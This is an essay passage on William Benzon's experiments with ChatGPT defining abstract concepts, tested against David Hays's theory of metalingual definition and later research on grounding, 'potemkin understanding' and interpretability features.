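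Benzon had hoped to resolve an abstract concept completely into definitions that contain no abstract words. By the end he was "not so sure" that he could. The chain had come back to where it started, because ChatGPT's definition of "nation" begins with "a group of people". The chain also contains a shorter circle, since ChatGPT defined culture partly as shared beliefs and said that culture shapes beliefs.

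Benzon came across another circular definition when he asked for the difference between a collection and a group. ChatGPT had just defined groups as collections of individuals. It started to define a collection as "a grouping of objects", then stopped mid-sentence. A technical fault, rather than the circularity, may have caused it to stop. When Benzon had it try again, it treated the two words as parallel and distinguished them by their members, with items in a collection and people in a group. A few days later it defined a collection as a group of items.

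Ordinary dictionaries are circular in the same way. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* describes a large cluster that makes up about 75% of the Kernel, the tenth of a dictionary that can define the rest. A reader can get from any word in this cluster to any other by following definitions, but can't get out of it that way, because those definitions use only words from the cluster.

Benzon wanted to stop at concrete words without looking them up, so a circle does not by itself defeat his hope. But his procedure was badly suited to testing this, because at every step he chose an abstract word and ignored the rest of the definition. The definition of "observation" came closest to perception, since it mentions sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, but it also contains "process" and "information", and Benzon went on to "understand". A proper attempt would have to follow every abstract word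 in every definition, which he thought pointless at that stage.

Some of the abstract vocabulary comes from the style of the definitions. In *ChatGPT defines 10 concrete terms*, Benzon asked about "cat", "rain", "tulip", "car", "food", "tree", "fire", "wind", "hole" and "animal". ChatGPT's general definitions of these everyday words contain abstract words, so looking up a concrete word in this style can lead a reader to abstract ones. For example, it defined a cat as a domesticated carnivorous mammal that people value for its companionship, and fire as a process in which substances combine chemically with oxygen. Its definitions for a professional biologist are even more technical.

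When Benzon asked for definitions suitable for a five-year-old, almost all the abstract words disappeared. A cat became a soft, furry friend that says "meow", and a hole became a space where you can put your hand or a toy, as in the sand at the beach. Asking for "nation" and "culture" in this style would have tested his earlier hope more fairly. It might not have worked, since some of the children's definitions rely on metaphor even for concrete things. ChatGPT said that rain is when the sky cries and that wind likes to dance.

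Benzon wondered how ChatGPT had learned to write definitions for different ages. The commenter gwern pointed out that the web is full of children's dictionaries and simplified explanations, so the model did not need to invent the style. Gwern also thought the definitions condescending, especially those for 11-year-olds, and added that a model that was just memorising would have produced better ones. This is a fair argument against simple copying, but it leaves open how much ChatGPT has learned about cats, because it has only words to go on for both "cat" and "justice".

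### Naming the word from its definition

On 4 March 2023, Benzon ran the chain in reverse, giving ChatGPT the definitions it had written a few days earlier and asking which word each one defined. Hays thought a translating machine would need this kind of lookup. ChatGPT correctly identified "culture", "beliefs", "evidence", "observation", "understanding" and "groups". It missed "nation", answering "community" and then, when Benzon had it regenerate the answer, "ethnic group".

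One of the six successes is weak evidence because Benzon's prompt for "groups" contained the answer, in a sentence from the original definition that begins "Groups can take many forms". Excluding that attempt, ChatGPT succeeded in five of six.

Benzon is also partly responsible for the failure on "nation". He used only the first sentence of the original definition, about people who share cultural, historical, linguistic or territorial ties and a sense of identity. He left out the next sentence, which said that a nation may also have its own political organisation, such as a government or a system of laws. Without it, "ethnic group" is a good answer, arguably better than "nation". ChatGPT drew this distinction itself later in the conversation, saying that a nation often has a stronger sense of political unity and its own institutions. By contrast, few other terms fit the definition of "evidence".

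Benzon asked what would happen with a hundred examples chosen at random, and how people would do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since answered the first question on a larger scale in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They showed the open model LLaMA3-70B 24 descriptions paired with the right words, then gave it a new description and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the intended word exactly. The model got 89% right on names of objects and 72% on 21,402 concepts from WordNet, a large database of English words. The researchers suggest that abstract or complex concepts are harder, and mention "have", "make" and "take" as difficult to describe precisely. "Ethnic group" would be wrong under their scoring, so some of the errors may be similarly reasonable answers.

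Xu and colleagues also scrambled the descriptions, and LLaMA3-70B still named 78% of the concepts when the words were in completely random order. Word order helped, but the words alone were usually enough. This limits what Benzon's reverse test can show about Hays's theory, in which the relations between the parts of a definition are essential. The words "senses", "sight" and "hearing" suggest observation in any order. Unlike the definition of charity, none of Benzon's seven definitions depends on who does what to whom, and why.

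### Definitions that are not stories

The definitions in the chain describe what members of a group share, what counts as support for a claim, or what it takes to comprehend something. None describes one person doing something to another, with a result that determines whether the word applies. Benzon had noticed this in the definition of "nation" but set it aside, saying it was more important that words were defining a word.

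In *ChatGPT explores the metalingual definition of some concepts from science*, a post from April 2024, Benzon collected ChatGPT's definitions of gravity, entropy, atomic bond, momentum, gene and molecule. ChatGPT defined momentum as an object's mass multiplied by its velocity, and also wrote this as an equation. It defined gravity as a force that grows with the masses of two objects and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Its definition of a molecule, two or more atoms held together by chemical bonds, describes parts and how they fit together. It gave several definitions of entropy, one for heat and work, another for information, and another that counts the microscopic arrangements a system can have.

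The definition of a gene is the closest to a story because it mentions instructions for making a protein or an RNA molecule, but even it has no character who acts for a reason.

Trying to use these definitions as Phillips used his definition of tragedy shows the difference. Every story in which something moves contains momentum, including the one about John and the river, but matching its events against a pattern would not show how much. Finding that requires multiplying John's mass by his speed. The story form works well for defining words like "charity" and "tragedy", which depend on what people do and why, but is of little use for defining a quantity.

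The science examples support the looser version of the theory that opens Benzon's post, in which a definition does not have to be a story. But under that version, ChatGPT's success at defining words is less informative, because physics textbooks and encyclopedias contain the same definitions in nearly the same words. Benzon did not ask ChatGPT to calculate momentum or to decide whether a particular arrangement of atoms is a molecule, so the science session had nothing comparable to the six stories about tragedy.

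## What Benzon concluded about ChatGPT's competence, and the objections

By mid-December 2022, Benzon had seen ChatGPT define abstract concepts and find them in stories too often to attribute it to chance. In *Abstract concepts and metalingual definition*, he rejected comparisons to monkeys pecking at typewriters and to "stochastic parrots". He called the behaviour deliberate, though he was unsure what that could mean for a machine. He concluded that ChatGPT has a competence that people can describe without knowing how its network works, and that such a description would help researchers study the network.

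### From regular answers to a competence grammar

Benzon took the term "competence" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from the use of that knowledge (performance). Chomsky assigned the hesitations and unfinished sentences of real speech to performance, which let him treat grammar as an exact formal system. In his 1976 paper with Benzon, Hays explained the distinction with a bicycle. A blueprint describes the finished bicycle, but an assembler needs the skill to take the parts in order and fasten them neatly, and may never have seen the blueprint. Hays wrote that a speaker's performance likewise need not physically include the grammar that a linguist offers.

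In ChatGPT's case, performance is what the network does while it generates an answer. Benzon thought this was too obscure to start from, since nobody can tell what 175 billion numerical weights do just by looking at them. Similarly, linguists who could watch every neuron in the brain would not understand the activity without some prior analysis of language. Benzon therefore started from the output, setting aside how ChatGPT builds sentences and looking at how it combines them to define a word or interpret a film.

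Benzon suggested that some of ChatGPT's weights represent patterns over words, in addition to the meanings of single words. Such a pattern is a frame with slots, and each slot takes either a suitable word or another frame. In a frame for charity, the slots would be the places in Hays's definition, and the slot for the motive would take another frame, for "reward". Benzon asked whether the cognitive networks that Hays's group drew in the 1970s could serve as a notation for these frames. A collection of frames described this way would be a competence grammar for part of what ChatGPT does. He thought the idea worth exploring, but he did not work out a network for any of ChatGPT's answers in the post.

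Benzon wanted researchers to keep the grammar even after they had found the matching weights. He appealed to the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a cognitive system must be explained at three levels: what it computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. Benzon's example was a word processor. Its designers describe its functions in a document, programmers write the program in a language such as C++, and a chip runs it as changing voltages. The same design could run on a different chip, and nobody could figure out how a word processor works by measuring the voltages.

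This argument supports describing ChatGPT at more than one level, but it gives little support for inferring what the weights contain from the answers, because if the levels are independent, very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The designers of a word processor write the design first and can check the program against it. Nobody wrote a design for charity into ChatGPT, so Benzon had to infer one from its answers, and more than one design fits them. A program with a charity frame and a program that had merely learned that texts about charity often contain the words "without expecting anything in return" would produce the same answer to Fritzon, that a gift made in hope of a return is not charity. Similarly, someone could draw an accurate blueprint of a finished bicycle even if Hays's assembler had built it without one.

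If ChatGPT applies frames, putting an unusual filler in a slot should not change its verdict, but moving a person from one slot to another should. Mere association does not predict this. For example, an admiral who secretly pays for a rival's piano lessons, wanting nothing in return, is a case of charity even if no text has ever mentioned one. It is not charity if the rival pays for the admiral's lessons in hope of a promotion. Benzon's published charity exchange has no pairs like this, and his tragedy stories could not distinguish a program that matched the whole pattern from one that checked only for a death. His competence grammar is therefore an untested hypothesis about ChatGPT's weights.

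### Values and the world outside the text

Benzon was more cautious about values. Justice and charity are moral concepts, so he asked whether ChatGPT's good answers meant that its values were aligned with ours, and replied, "I don't know." He also doubted that it could have values at all, because it had no connection to the external world, had no responsibility for its own upkeep, and only generated strings of language. He wondered whether a system has to be in the world, in some deep sense, before it can value anything.

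He found this consistent with *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, a book by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith that he was reading at the time. Smith argues that existing AI systems "do not know what they are talking about" because they cannot distinguish their own internal states from the states of the world they represent. For example, a program that has stored the sentence "the bridge is open" would have to treat the sentence's truth as depending on the actual bridge to know what it is talking about. Smith thinks this requires engaging with the world and deferring to it, and that connecting symbols to sensors would not be enough.

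Benzon nonetheless asked readers to consider how a competence grammar might improve benchmarks and help align ChatGPT's behaviour with human values. The two positions are compatible, since developers can change how a system behaves whether or not it values anything. The case for benchmarks is stronger. If a grammar included a rule that ChatGPT's charity frame requires a recipient in need, testers could check this with stories about gifts to millionaires. Such a grammar would help less with alignment, because someone can understand charity very well and still exploit it, as a swindler who collects for a fake orphanage does.

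Another problem is whose definition to use. Benzon quoted the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who said that whether it is all right to leave a closet door open depends on how tidy the people are, whose house it is, and whether the closet is temperature-controlled. Choi concluded that such rules can't be written down as universal truths, which would make it hard to write a single frame for "considerate".

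Benzon's more recent writing offers little evidence of whether he has changed his mind. His January 2026 blog post *LLMs, hallucinations, and language as cultural technology @3QD* introduced an article that covers hallucinations and the account of AI as a cultural technology. One section of the article describes language as "mechanistic" without explaining the term, so in the post Benzon let Anthropic's model Claude explain it. He had also used Claude to create text for the article. Claude's explanation is weak evidence of what Benzon himself now thinks about concepts in language models.

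### Parrots and ungrounded words

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that put words together according to how they combine in the training text, without reference to meaning. Benzon mentioned these parrots alongside monkeys at typewriters, but monkeys type at random, while a stochastic parrot follows the regularities of an enormous body of text, so its output should be regular too. The regularity that impressed Benzon is therefore not evidence against the view that ChatGPT is a stochastic parrot. For that, he needed cases that a program could not get right by following word patterns alone.

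The philosophical basis for this view is an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, they argued that nobody can learn meaning from linguistic form alone, so a model trained only on text can't grasp it. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and could learn to predict their messages accurately without ever seeing the things the messages are about.

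Benzon once held that meaning exists in people's heads and not in texts. In *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)*, he quoted a March 2023 reply from a commenter called B333, who pointed out that "the man rode the horse" is a likelier sentence than "the horse rode the man" because men do ride horses. On this view, text is an imperfect map of reality, and would remain one if coloured dots replaced all the words. *Understanding AI* (2024) also argues that large amounts of text mirror the world, and concludes that language models understand language in an elementary way.

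The dots show the limit of this reply. A reader of dots could learn that one kind of thing rides another without learning that the second is a horse. Not knowing this matters less for "charity" if Hays was right that its meaning lies in relations among a giver, an act and a motive, because text records many such relations. But the definition of charity also refers to people and nice acts, and defining those eventually requires concrete words like "horse".

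Other philosophers disagree about whether ChatGPT's sentences mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if there are certain intentions behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. They also reject the reply, close to what Benzon wrote about justice in June 2024, that relations between concepts are enough to fix meanings. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the outputs can have meaning and be true or false, drawing on the intentions behind the system's design. Benzon's claim about competence does not depend on which side is right, just as a calculator can add correctly even if its "12" owes its meaning entirely to the people who built and use it.

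Harnad's objection is closer to Hays's theory. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) says that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to the things they refer to. Harnad set out the reasoning in *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, an exchange with GPT-4. A creature first learns how to treat a category of things, such as by eating edible mushrooms and leaving poisonous ones, and can then attach a name to the category. With enough grounded names, it can learn further categories from words alone. For example, someone who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one. Harnad puts the smallest defining set from the dictionary studies at about 1,000 words. A language model contains countless such sets, but none is connected to the world.

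A colleague of Harnad's proposed that a chatbot could connect its words to things afterwards, by learning from video, handling objects through a robot body, and associating the essential words with what it found. Harnad replied that there are no ready-made entities for the words to attach to, because the robot must first learn to sort its world by acting in it. Until then, he said, a language model would be as useless to it as "a bible to a baby", though he accepted that the model could later serve as a tutor.

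Harnad is right that words can't sort the mushrooms for the robot. His reply is less convincing against a robot that already has a language model and then learns to sort mushrooms with its own cameras and hands. If it picks the edible ones and calls them edible, it is hard to see why it should matter that it learned the words first.

Harnad says that everyone should be surprised by how well ChatGPT does, and he suggests that constraints in language itself, which appear only at very large scale, help make up for the missing grounding. He does not predict that ChatGPT will fail Benzon's tests. The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz draws a stronger conclusion from the same success in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*. He says that words in a model are "pure relations" with no content of their own, yet the model learns to talk. Benzon can accept most of what Harnad says, since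 he too doubted that ChatGPT knows what it is talking about. Evidence that models define concepts correctly and then misapply them would do more to weaken Benzon's claim of competence.

### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues looked for this failure. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills the gap in a poem with a word that does not rhyme, and then acknowledges that it doesn't rhyme. They named such failures "potemkins", after the sham villages.

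They first argued that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition exposes the mistake. They defined an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each use of the concept valid (1) or invalid (0), with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that no person with a wrong interpretation could answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* agrees with *f\** on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere.

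The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts, using definitions as keystones. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. They failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them. The published classification figure is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 stands for chance.

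They also asked models to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then to judge it in a separate query. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, criticises the study for having no human comparison. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, and many people can give examples of a concept they can't define. The author still thought people would do better than the models. The post also objects to the doubling and halves all three error rates to undo it. But Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the classification rate, so the post's corrected figures for producing and editing examples are too low.

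The part of the study most relevant to Hays's theory is the one the post mocks, the use of test material from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The models read 40 forum posts about quarrels and suspicions and decided whether each writer showed a bias such as naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Three experts labelled each case by majority vote. Like charity, naive cynicism depends on what people do and why. The writers were not trying to illustrate it, so their posts were much harder material than Benzon's blacksmith story.

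Some of the other tasks were hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept being tested. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. A person who understands the idea could easily slip. Benzon could use Chomsky's distinction to attribute such slips to performance rather than competence. But if every failure is a matter of performance, no result could show that ChatGPT lacks a competence, and claiming that it has one would be uninformative. GPT-4o's judgements of its own examples are harder to excuse, since they often conflicted on yes-or-no questions.

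All seven models are now out of date, though GPT-4o was new when Benzon ran his 2024 sessions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended the self-checking test to 491 concepts and ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Newer models have since superseded these too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' self-agreement was 0.89 after they produced one valid example of a concept, but only 0.60 after they produced a list of examples.

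Benzon ran a version of this test when he gave ChatGPT its own stories about justice. A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. In a medical comparison, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. The comparison covered only ten models, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within a single model. Even so, a model could write a doubtful story about justice and later approve it for the same bad reason.

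Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can judge definitions. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and spoiled each one by deleting a phrase or swapping words, such as removing "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. All five models did better on the spoiled definitions than on the correct ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. GPT-5.2 and most of the others rejected many correct definitions, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to notice problems and accept the definition anyway. Some of the rejections may be fair criticism of a terse standard, but the results still suggest that these models find fault with a definition more easily than they recognise a good one.

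The most recent study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), tested models with public weights on visual puzzles covering 16 concepts, with ten test questions for each puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63% of the questions correctly. It solved at least one question in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in 23%. A model with a 63% chance on every question would get all ten right in about 1% of puzzles, so Qwen3.5-27B seems to have fully grasped some rules and only partly grasped others.

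None of this covers the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the new meanings that Wu and Xiao supplied, which suggests that the gap between defining a concept and applying it has narrowed, at least for short questions. For the models of Benzon's time, the gap was wide enough that a good definition of justice was a poor guide to how ChatGPT would judge a case.

One way to close the gap is to count a definition as correct only if it works in place of the word. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, researchers taught models an invented word for a concept found in data, and the models could then describe the word in English. The researchers replaced the word with this description in a prompt and checked whether it produced the same behaviour. In Hays's theory, too, a definiens should be able to replace its definiendum.

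### Features and the relations between them

Benzon had hoped that researchers could learn from a competence grammar what to look for inside a model. In 2024 Anthropic reported finding millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that tends to respond to one concept. Anthropic noted that many features respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. Benzon said in his June 2024 post on justice that he would have expected this, but he was uneasy because the account gave him no sense that a model captures relations between words. He also worried that talk of features encourages people to treat a pattern of relations as a thing.

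Benzon recalled asking the neuroscientist Walter Freeman about single neurons that respond to something as specific as a monkey's paw. Freeman replied that one is bound to find some neurons with odd responses in such a complex system. Benzon also quoted the blogger Robert_AIZI on Anthropic's best-known feature, which responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. Robert_AIZI argued that the bridge is irrelevant in a typical text where the feature is active, so naming the feature after it is like calling water "the drowning liquid".

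Hays's theory gives some reason to be less worried. In Phillips's network, "tragedy" was also a single node, and a metalingual arc connected it to the pattern of events. A feature that responds both to definitions of justice and to stories about it might serve as such a node. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly treat features as the basis of conceptual understanding, the lowest of their three levels. They argue that such findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate linguistic patterns. But a node doesn't define anything without its arcs, and Benzon was right to ask about them.

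Researchers have since paid more attention to relations. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) studies the tables of weights that convert words into numbers and back, which most interpretability research had not examined. The relations between words in these tables are the same for every input. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes features whose arrangement reflects analogies and hierarchies, and calls individual features "only part of the puzzle". In *LLMs think in circles*, Bachman describes a series of 2026 papers from the interpretability company Goodfire on how pieces of encoded knowledge fit together into shapes.

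These findings partly answer Benzon's worry, but most of the relations they describe are the wrong kind for a charity frame. Analogies and hierarchies connect concepts in the same way in every text, whereas the relations in a charity story connect a particular giver with a particular receiver and change when the two trade places. To find Benzon's frames, researchers would have to identify internal activity that represents who fills which slot, then alter it in an open model and see whether the model's verdict on the story also changes.
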